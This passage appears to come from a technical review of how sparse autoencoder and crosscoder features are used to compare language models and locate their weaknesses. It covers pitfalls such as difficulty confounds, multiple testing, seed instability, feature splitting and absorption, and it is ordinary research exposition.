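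To interpret a feature, the researchers take up to 50 of the words on which it is most active. They keep the feature if the median gap between the models is above 0.1 in probability or above 1 in log-probability. A log-probability gap of 1 means one model gives the word about 2.7 times the probability the other does. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a label for the group of words and checks it in a second pass, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels. They originally filtered features with a t-test, but some features passed even though the supposedly better model was often worse on individual words. So they switched to medians, which a few large gaps can't distort.

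They applied the method to two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, using about 80 million words of web pages, scientific papers, code, books and encyclopedia articles. Perplexity in the table below measures how badly a model predicts this text overall, so lower is better.

| Models | Perplexity | First model does better on | Second model does better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 9.86, 8.77 | Tabs in narrative text | Casual dialogue and vernacular speech |
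| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | 9.80, 8.76 | Notes about original illustrations in HTML files | "wood" written for "would" |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 9.86, 13.91 | Library source attributions | "were" after "if you" |
| OLMo 2 7B and its preference-trained version | 9.80, 12.76 | "said" in fictional dialogue | "have a word with" |
| Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B | 9.86, 9.80 | Opening quotation marks after two tabs | Whitespace between sentences |

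These comparisons show differences that overall perplexity does not. Llama's chat version predicts the text much worse than the base model overall, but it does better on 17 of the 26 features on which they differ. Llama and OLMo models of the same size have almost the same perplexity, but they differ on more features than any other pair. Many of those features concern tabs and spaces, and some of the differences may come from how each family splits text into tokens.

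However, the number of features is a poor guide to the number of differences. Four of the five features on which OLMo 2 7B beat the 13B model describe the same HTML note, with the same median gap of 0.944. A feature's label may also not describe the source of a gap. One feature on which Llama 2 13B supposedly does better is labeled "Descriptions of landscape features and human interactions with natural and cultivated environments". After the researchers removed the words that didn't fit this label, the median gap in probability was 0.003, so the models hardly differ on landscapes. The gap that put the feature on the list must have come largely from the other words.

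Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the differences appear in text that the models generate. They picked eight strings from the features that separate Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B and counted them in 500 free generations from each model. Six differed significantly in the predicted direction on the Mann–Whitney test, which counts pairs in the same way as AUC. Only three of the six (tabs, "https" and commas) would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. The check is still valuable because the generated text was not used to find the features.

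BehaviorBox takes its embeddings from Longformer and one probability from each model under comparison, so it doesn't use either model's internal activity. Each feature describes a kind of text together with a pattern of scores, and researchers can't ablate it in Llama or OLMo because neither model contains it. A label such as "vernacular speech" can suggest a text claim but can't support a feature claim. Researchers could test the text claim by rewriting the same passage in standard spelling.

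### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder does use internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe it as a way of learning one dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which avoids having to match two separate dictionaries by their labels. The crosscoder produces a single list of activities $z$ from both models' vectors, but it has a separate decoder for each model:

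$$\hat{x}^{(1)} = W^{(1)} z + b^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{x}^{(2)} = W^{(2)} z + b^{(2)}$$

Each feature $j$ then has two directions, $d_j^{(1)}$ and $d_j^{(2)}$, and their lengths indicate how much each model uses it:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{(2)} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{(1)} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{(1)} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{(2)} \rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 0 means that only the first model has the feature, 1 means that only the second has it, and 0.5 means that they share it equally. For example, a length of 1 in the first model and 3 in the second gives 0.83.

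Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to study SimPO, a training method that makes a model more likely to give answers people prefer. They compared Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version further trained with SimPO. This direct comparison found no feature that clearly belonged to only one model. Most values of $\Delta$ were between 0.3 and 0.6.

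The researchers then compared each model with the original Gemma, before any instruction tuning. They found 113 new features in the instruction-tuned model and 92 in the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus described these features from the texts that activated them and sorted them into 30 categories in seven classes. The researchers calculated the share of each model's new features in each class and reported the relative change. The published shares fit totals of 112 and 89 features, and the last column converts them into counts.

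| Class | Share before SimPO | Share after SimPO | Relative change | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Information processing | 16.96% | 17.98% | +6.0% | 19 → 16 |
| Format and structure | 10.71% | 11.24% | +4.9% | 12 → 10 |
| User interaction | 14.29% | 12.36% | −13.5% | 16 → 11 |
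| Specialised capabilities | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 → 21 |
| Error handling | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 → 4 |

The 32.8% increase in the share of safety features comes from one extra feature on a shorter list. A simple test of the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.34, and the evidence for changes in the other classes is weaker still. The largest changes are in single categories. The share of instruction-following features rose by 151.7%, as their number went from two to four, and the share of hallucination-detection features fell by 68.5%, as their number went from four to one.

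Boughorbel and colleagues connect these shifts to ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which calculates Elo ratings from people's votes between chatbots. SimPO raised Gemma's overall rating by 20 points, or 15 after LMArena's correction for style. In maths, a gain of 10 points became a loss of 12 after the correction. The researchers say that the linguistic features explain the gains in English, German and Chinese, and that the ratings reflect the fall in specialised capabilities, which they describe as code and maths.

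The feature changes match the ratings only loosely. The specialised class includes creative writing and role-play but has no category for maths. Coding features fell by 28.1%, yet the coding rating rose with or without the style correction. Instruction following tied for the largest relative increase in features, but its corrected rating rose by only 8 points, about half the overall gain. Ratings fell in Japanese and Korean despite the rise in linguistic features, and the researchers suggest that the crosscoder's training data contained too little of those languages. In another version of the paper, Boughorbel and colleagues report the same feature shares but a style-corrected maths *gain* of 11 points. In both versions they say that the ratings reflect the fall in code and maths features, so the explanation seems flexible enough to fit either result.

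The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders. A second training run on the same pair of models might produce a somewhat different list too, so without such a repeat it isn't clear how much of the shift is due to SimPO. Boughorbel and colleagues didn't intervene on the features, and they acknowledge that their analysis can't establish that the feature changes caused the performance changes. Crosscoder features can be tested causally, since Minder and colleagues found chat-specific features that were causally effective, including ones for false information and for refusals. Researchers at OpenAI have also intervened on features when comparing fine-tuned models.

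### Do SAE features predict better than simpler methods?

A feature could be useful for prediction even if its causal role is unknown. To judge whether it is, researchers need to compare SAE features with predictors that require less compute, such as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included identifying front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and AI-written text. For each task, they selected the SAE features whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features, and trained a logistic regression on those features' activations. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the model's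 raw activations.

One study tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of baseline methods improved performance. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were added. SAE probes also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, they did worse than logistic regression.

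The result depends on how strong the baselines are. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text won on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when they used each feature's maximum across all tokens while the baselines were still limited to the last token. Once the baselines could also use all tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* had reported an advantage for SAE features, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that its baseline probes used a single token.

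SAE features did have one advantage in that the researchers could read their labels and the texts that activated them. Using a feature for ungrammatical text, they found sentences that were wrongly marked as correct in a well-known grammar dataset. On these sentences, this single feature did better than logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels. However, logistic regression could also have revealed the problem, because most of the supposedly correct sentences it flagged were ungrammatical.

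The targets in these tasks are properties of text, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether SAE features can predict a model's own errors. The same limitation applies to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede et al., 2025), which used SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to detect bugs in code that neither model had written. Every buggy function in its dataset comes with a repaired version, which is a good design because the two versions share a topic and most of their text. Other researchers have applied contrastive selection to code that a model wrote itself.

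Melo and colleagues selected features by the average size of the change in activity between the buggy and repaired versions, ignoring its direction. A feature that rises by 2 in half the pairs and falls by 2 in the other half scores 2, even though its difference in means is zero. They gave the selected features to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged functions that are buggy with the share of buggy functions it flags.

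| Dataset | Pairs of functions | Best SAE result (F1) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

On balanced data like these, a program that called every function buggy would have an F1 of 0.67, the same as the HumanEval result. The score of 0.89 is much better, but it comes from the smallest dataset. Holding out 20% of its 90 pairs leaves about 36 functions for testing, so one or two mistakes would noticeably change the score. The researchers also tried every layer and several numbers of features, and they describe no separate validation data for choosing among them, so the best score on such a small test set is likely to be partly luck.

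They report that SAE features beat both word-count classifiers and three language models fine-tuned on the same data. These are reasonable text baselines, but the study has no probe on the raw activations of GPT-2 or Gemma, so it can't show whether the SAE added anything to what those activations already contained. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe could well have matched or beaten the SAE features.

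A simple baseline also does well at comparing models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using an SAE-based method and a baseline in which a language model described the differences. The two methods were similarly accurate. Both detected that the preview version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. The language model described the tables as a way "to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method identified pipe and hyphen characters. The SAE method was also more explicit about a rise in mathematical notation, so it may be better at detecting specific surface details.

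### Why good prediction leaves the cause open

Testing on held-out data guards against correlations that exist only in the sample used to find them. But held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they share its accidental patterns. One feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' study distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, though it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so the feature worked on held-out texts too. Another feature, for strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78.

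Data from a different source is a stricter test. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Even a correlation that holds in every dataset may not be causal. If longer functions contain more bugs in every Java project, a feature that tracks length will predict bugs in all of them, but setting that feature to zero in Gemma would not repair any code. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics. Similarly, features that seem to mark reasoning may only respond to words that are common in reasoning texts.

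A probe can also draw on any information in the model's activity, including information that later layers don't use. A feature with an accurate label could therefore predict wrong answers well without affecting them.

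## How difficulty, benchmark mix and selection create false links

Question difficulty is the most obvious reason a feature might predict wrong answers without affecting them. Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark's 500 easy questions correctly and 40% of its 500 hard ones. A "dates" feature is active on 50 of the easy questions and 350 of the hard ones, and has no effect on any answer.

| | Right where active | Right where inactive | Gap |
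|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 of 50 (90%) | 405 of 450 (90%) | 0 |
| Hard questions | 140 of 350 (40%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 0 |
| All questions | 185 of 400 (46.25%) | 465 of 600 (77.5%) | 31.25 points |

Accuracy is 31 points lower on questions where the feature is active, yet the feature makes no difference among the easy questions or among the hard ones. The gap arises because 87.5% of the questions with the feature are hard, compared with 25% of those without it. Chance can't explain the gap, since a standard test of the two accuracies gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, and a larger benchmark would make the p-value smaller.

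The mix can even hide a benefit. If the feature raised accuracy by 5 points in both groups, the model would correctly answer 51.25% of the questions with the feature, still 26 points below its accuracy on the rest. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Bohacek and colleagues call the problem the "hard-question confound" and leave its correction to future work. The usual correction is to stratify, which means comparing only questions of similar difficulty and then averaging the gaps. In the table, that gives zero. Regression does the same job when difficulty is a number:

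$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = a + \beta z + \gamma d$$

Here $z$ is the feature's activity, $d$ is the question's difficulty, and $\beta$ is the link that remains when comparing questions of equal difficulty. The formula assumes that each step in difficulty shifts the left-hand side by the same amount. If that is wrong, $\beta$ can include some of the effect of difficulty.

### How much difficulty explains in practice

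*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that many studies predict a model's success on reasoning problems from its hidden states, the internal vectors that an SAE also takes as input, and that some report an AUC above 0.9. Most of these studies don't control for problem difficulty. In one study that compared attempts at the same problem, effect sizes fell as low as $d = 0.13$.

Hidden states carry information about difficulty. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a probe's output still correlated with difficulty after the researchers controlled for the model's uncertainty about the next token. An SAE trained on hidden states probably has features whose activations vary with difficulty, however those features are labeled.

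Correcting for question category may leave little of a feature's apparent link to performance. The questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fall into three categories, with accuracies of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. A probe on the hidden state predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than the best baseline that used the prompt and its category. Its margin was +3.0 points within one category and −2.5 within another, while results varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds. The probe was more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, beating a word-based baseline by 7.4 points. This makes sense because correctness depends not only on what the model does, as refusal does, but also on facts that the model may not represent at all.

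Stratifying requires a good measure of difficulty. If a random 20% of the questions in each group of the table carry the wrong difficulty label, accuracy on the questions labelled easy is 58% where the feature is active and 86% where it isn't. On those labelled hard, it is 42% and 61%. The average gap is still 24 points, so stratifying by these imperfect labels removes only about a quarter of the original gap.

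The share of other models that answer a question correctly is a reasonable measure of its difficulty, but it misses what is hard for this model in particular. One study discussed in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* concluded that hidden states encode this model-specific difficulty. The model's own success rate on the question would reflect it too, but that rate is unsuitable as a measure of difficulty because it is what the researcher wants to explain.

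Stratifying by difficulty can also hide a real effect. Suppose dates do make questions hard, and only 25% of the 400 dated questions would be hard without them, the same share as among the other 600. Removing the dates would then raise accuracy on those 400 from 46.25% to 77.5%. The table would still show no gap in either difficulty group, because the dates lower accuracy by turning easy questions into hard ones. To test the text claim, researchers would have to measure difficulty on versions of the questions without dates.

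### Features that occur in only some benchmarks

Whole benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and Competency Gaps averages a feature's scores only over the benchmarks in which the feature is active. Suppose a model scores 80% on benchmark A and 30% on benchmark B, and no feature is linked to correctness within either benchmark. A feature active in both scores 55%. A feature active only in A scores 80% and looks like a strength, while one active only in B scores 30% and looks like a weakness.

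Requiring each feature to appear in a minimum number of benchmarks helps only partly. Suppose ten benchmarks have accuracies from 30% to 75% in steps of 5 points. A feature found only in the five hardest benchmarks would have an average accuracy of 40%, and one found only in the five easiest would have an average of 65%. Both would meet the five-benchmark minimum in the revised version of the paper.

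A better remedy is to subtract the model's accuracy on each benchmark before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_c|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}_c}\Big(\chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} - \text{accuracy}_b\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_c$ is the set of benchmarks in which feature $c$ is active. Every feature in the two examples then gets a score of zero. The subtraction doesn't help with differences inside a benchmark, which can be just as large, as they are between topics in MATH.

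### Length, format, topic, translation and templates

Length can distort a score through the pooling method alone. Imagine a feature that marks the start of a prompt and is active once in every question, at strength 5. It carries no information about the question. Half the questions have 20 tokens and the model gets 80% of them right, and half have 100 tokens and it gets 40% right. The feature's mean activity is 0.25 on the short questions and 0.05 on the long ones, so its score is

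$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.4}{0.25 + 0.05} = 0.73$$

although the model's accuracy is 0.60. For a feature that is active a fixed number of times, averaging over tokens lets short questions dominate. Summing has the opposite fault. A feature that is equally active on every token would score 0.47 with a sum, because the long questions would get five times the weight.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how much such differences can matter. They gave four models prompts from eleven simple tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For selected features, they regressed the log-probability of the expected answer on how far the model's activity pointed in the feature's direction. They then grouped prompts with the same answer and length, and split each regression coefficient into a part from differences within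 groups and a part from differences between them. The between-group part had a median share of 63% for GPT-2, 82% for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. An analysis that ignored the groups would mostly have compared prompts with different answers or lengths.

Guo and colleagues therefore worked only within groups, which left few prompts in each group. No group in their evaluation set had more than 11 prompts, and no group in the antonym task had more than two. Stratifying on several properties at once will produce similarly small groups in most benchmarks. Regression avoids this only by assuming a shape for each effect.

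Answer format changes the score a model can get by guessing. If a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, it will score 40% on open questions, 55% with four options and 70% with two. A feature that is active on lettered options would then be linked to scores at least 15 points higher than on open questions, even though the model knows the same share of the answers. Researchers can avoid this by comparing questions within one format or correcting the scores for guessing.

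Topic is harder to deal with, because a feature and a topic may always occur together. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data for a translation model in which all doctors are male and all men are doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine Spanish article "el" could respond to either property, and it would be impossible to determine which from those data. Finding out would require adding sentences with only one of the properties, such as ones about male nurses. Similarly, stratifying by topic works only if each topic has some questions with the feature and some without.

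A "dates" feature could also predict failure on questions about recent years simply because the model's training data didn't cover the events. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, baselines that used only the text could tell with about 95% accuracy whether a question was about something after the model's training cutoff, based on the year in the question.

Translating a benchmark introduces errors into its questions. If a translator garbles 10% of them, a feature for awkward phrasing will be active on those questions and predict failure, however well the model handles the language. Fluent speakers can find the garbled questions, but hiring them for dozens of languages is expensive. A second, independent translation is a cheaper check, since a model that struggles with the language should struggle with both versions.

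Prompt templates, the fixed wording around each question, can make a feature track which benchmark a question comes from. Guo and colleagues used 20 templates for questions about capitals but only one for two-digit subtraction. A feature that responds to that one template would be active on every subtraction question, so a researcher couldn't tell from the data whether it responds to the template or to subtraction. Putting every question into every template separates the two.

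### Features that respond to a mistake

When researchers measure a feature's activity on the model's answer as well as the question, the feature may become active only after the model has made a mistake. Suppose a model writes 200 solutions and gets half of them wrong. A feature for self-correction becomes active in 30 of the wrong solutions, after the mistake, and in 5 of the correct ones. Of the solutions with the feature, 86% are wrong, compared with 42% of the others. But the feature didn't cause those mistakes. It may even be why the model recovered in the 5 correct solutions, in which case ablating it would lower accuracy.

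Measuring feature activity only on the prompt rules this out, because the prompt comes before the answer. But prompt activity can still correlate with difficulty, and it misses anything that goes wrong while the model is working. A compromise is to measure activity from the start of the solution and stop before the mistake, if someone can locate the mistake.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) combined this compromise with matched pairs. Looped models pass their activity through the same layers several times. The study used the first 48 tokens of solutions that hadn't stated an answer by then, and paired a right and a wrong solution to the same question so that difficulty was identical within each pair. A probe on the hidden states picked the right solution in 71% of 237 pairs.

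The probe's result may not reflect correctness. In 78% of the pairs, the correct solution took longer to state its answer, so the probe may have detected only that the model was about to give its answer early. A classifier that used only the words in the same 48 tokens picked the correct solution in 76% of pairs. Comparing solutions to the same question removes every confound that belongs to the question, but none that differ between attempts.

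### Tens of thousands of tests

If a researcher tests each of an SAE's 65,536 features for a link with correctness at p < 0.01, about 655 will pass on average even if no feature has any such link. Features that tend to be active together also produce false positives together, so one benchmark might give a few dozen and another several thousand.

Rare features can raise the number of false alarms further, because common tests assume that each average draws on many questions. In the earlier benchmark, the model got 350 of 1,000 questions wrong. If a feature is active on only four of those 1,000 questions, equally strongly on each, and the model got all four wrong, the t-test from the previous section gives a p-value of 0.006, even though four questions picked at random would all be wrong 1.5% of the time. A dictionary full of such features would give about 970 false alarms. A feature that is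 active on thousands of questions has the same problem if a few of them account for most of its activity.

A shuffled-label test avoids the assumption. The researcher keeps each feature's activity as it is, shuffles the marks among the questions, recalculates the difference, and repeats this $B$ times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large}}{B + 1}$$

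This comes to about 0.015 for the feature active on four questions. The researcher can account for the number of features in the dictionary by recording the largest difference among all features in each shuffle, and accepting only features whose observed difference exceeds nearly all of these maxima.

Shuffling marks across the whole benchmark destroys their link with difficulty, so the 31-point gap of the "dates" feature would look extraordinary. If the researcher shuffles marks separately within the easy questions and within the hard ones, the shuffled gaps will also average 31 points, and the feature will correctly look ordinary.

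Other corrections change the threshold. Dividing 0.01 by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, requires a p-value below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and will miss many modest but real links. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of false discoveries on the list. It sorts the $m$ p-values and accepts the smallest $k$ of them, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

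With $m = 65{,}536$ and $q = 0.1$, a list of 1,000 features requires the thousandth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0015. Unrelated features would produce about 100 p-values that low, a tenth of the list. Guo and colleagues used this procedure with $q = 0.05$ to choose their features. The procedure's guarantee holds on average over many studies, and only for tests that are independent or related in certain ways.

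*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a method that accounts for correlations between features. It gives every feature a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link with the labels. A classifier then learns from both the real and fake features. If a feature is irrelevant, its copy is as likely as the original to get the larger weight. The number of copies that clearly beat their originals therefore estimates how many originals clearly beat their copies by luck.

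Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M on film-review sentences, and 129 passed with a target of 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features "genuinely encode" information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The method doesn't support either claim, because a feature can fail if the test is too weak to detect its link to sentiment, and it can pass if it responds to something that goes with sentiment in these reviews, such as a film's genre. The guarantee on false discoveries also requires knowing how the features' activities are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated the distribution with a bell curve, which fits poorly because the activities are never negative and are often exactly zero.

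These corrections only guard against chance associations, so the "dates" feature, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻²⁴, would remain significant after any of them.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether many components of its activity correlated with the sentiment. Some did at p < 0.05, though the network had learned nothing. The researchers say correcting for multiple tests would remove these results.

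In their next experiment, they trained probes for sentiment on the real BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing, but none did statistically distinguishably better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A random network still passes on some information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use a word such as "terrible" to predict sentiment. The sentiment probes had found a real pattern in the text, which no correction for multiple tests would remove, but their success was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

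The same control would suit studies of performance differences. Researchers could run the benchmark through a randomised copy of the model and check whether its activity predicts the real model's errors as well as the real features do. If it does, the link most likely comes from the wording of the questions. If the real features predict the errors better, that still would not show that they cause them, because a trained model also represents how obscure a question is better than a random one does.

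### Choosing and testing on the same questions

Selecting the features with the largest accuracy gaps makes their effects look larger than they are. Suppose 65,536 features unrelated to accuracy are each active on 400 of the 1,000 questions, independently of one another. The accuracy gap for one feature has a standard error of 3.1 points. The largest gap will typically be about 4.3 standard errors, or 13 points. On new questions, the expected gap for that feature is zero.

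Even when a gap is real, it tends to be smaller than measured. If the true gaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, then the true gap is on average $1^2/(1^2 + 3^2)$, or a tenth, of the measured one. A feature with a measured gap of 12 points would have a true gap of about 1.2 points on average.

The remedy is to choose features on some questions and measure them on others. Guo and colleagues chose theirs on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755, after removing ten evaluation prompts that also appeared in the first set. Near-copies of a question should also go on the same side of the split. Splitting leaves fewer questions for each step, but the second step requires far fewer tests. With ten features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001 instead of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A split still wouldn't expose the false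 link for the "dates" feature, because its 31-point gap would appear on both sides.

Enkhbayar's study shows how reusing data can make a result look stronger. It reports 77.4% accuracy for a classifier tested on the same sentences it was trained on. It also reports a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79 between the selected and rejected features and calls this a large and meaningful separation, but the features were selected using the same statistic that $d$ compares. Splitting random numbers from a normal distribution into the top quarter and the rest would give a $d$ of about 2.5.

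## Errors introduced by the autoencoder and its labels

Even a well-balanced benchmark can produce a false link if the SAE's features are faulty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions of each of four kinds, and the model is weak at history but has no trouble with dates:

| | With a date | Without a date |
|---|---|---|
| History | 40 of 100 right | 40 of 100 right |
| Other subjects | 80 of 100 right | 80 of 100 right |

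The Competency Gaps score is the model's average mark, weighted by a feature's activity. A perfect "dates" feature, equally active on all 200 dated questions and inactive on the rest, would score 60%, the same as the model's overall accuracy. A perfect "history" feature would score 40%. Real SAEs have faults that can move the "dates" feature's score well away from 60%, even though dates don't affect the model's accuracy here.

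### Other seeds, other features

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are generated from a number called a seed. If SAEs found a model's true features, the seed would hardly matter. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the pairs' total cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

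Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, each with 32,000 features, shared 42%. When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries, and higher for ReLU SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found overlap above 90%.

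Many features found in only one of the two SAEs had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in a detection test. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A good label is therefore no evidence that a second training run would find the same feature.

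If the 30% figure also held for a model's weakest features, about six in a list of 20 weaknesses would have a counterpart in a second SAE. The number could well be lower, because rare features are the most likely to get extreme scores by chance, and Paulo and Belrose found that the very rarest features had no counterpart under any other seed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) gives a less pessimistic account. It found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has little effect and tends to respond to a rare surface form. The unstable features also lie in regions of activation space that do recur across seeds. For example, two SAEs might divide the same region differently, one into months and years and the other into early and late dates. Their ranked tables would differ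 but contain much the same information.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE of the BatchTopK type, a variant of TopK, shared 2% of its features with the reference when trained on 5 million tokens and 29% when trained on 50 million. Yet at 50 million tokens it reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. With different seeds, they would probably have shared even fewer features.

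Researchers can check for seed dependence by training a second SAE from a different seed and looking for features with similar activity on the benchmark questions. Comparing labels is not enough, since two features can share a broad label but differ in activity. Agreement between features at neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, may partly reflect a shared seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in the collection started from the same one.

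### Larger dictionaries split and recombine features

Dictionary size also changes which features a researcher can rank. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. They added individual features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature had supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the feature had duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented.

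A small SAE can miss a model's weakness entirely because it has no feature for the subject. Larger SAEs contained features for subjects that smaller ones lacked, but they also split some of the smaller ones' features into several. In one earlier case, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became separate features for letters, digits and ordinary text that had been encoded.

Splitting a feature makes scores noisier because each new feature covers fewer questions. The "dates" feature in the example covers 200 questions, so its score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If a larger dictionary splits it into ten kinds of date with 20 questions each, the standard error of each score rises to about 11 points, and some of the ten will look like strengths or weaknesses by chance.

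Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and shape, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, so only the "blue square" feature is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's arrangement. They found real examples by training one SAE on another's decoder directions. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

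In the benchmark above, a large SAE might have one feature for historical dates, which would score 40%, and another for dates in other subjects, which would score 80%. The table would then list one date feature among the model's weaknesses and another among its strengths, although only the subject affects accuracy. The label of Llama's low-scoring feature "Historical date and time period formatting" also combines history, dates and formatting, and we can't tell from the score which of them is responsible.

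Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes. If a smaller SAE has separate features for "dates" and "history", their scores of 60% and 40% would point to history. This comparison requires questions like the ones in the table, where each property also occurs without the other.

### When a specific feature takes over

In a fault called absorption, a general feature fails to activate wherever a more specific one does. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a "math" feature that fails to activate when an "algebra" feature does. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case, in which a feature for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

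This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a historical date needs one unit of a "dates" direction and one unit of a "history" direction, at right angles to each other. With a separate feature for each, the activities add up to 2. A single "historical dates" feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This makes the penalty smaller, so training favours the single feature and leaves the general "dates" feature inactive.

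The "dates" feature would then be active only on the 100 dated questions about other subjects, and its score would rise from 60% to 80%. A reader would conclude that the model is good with dates except historical ones, even though it is equally bad at history questions without dates.

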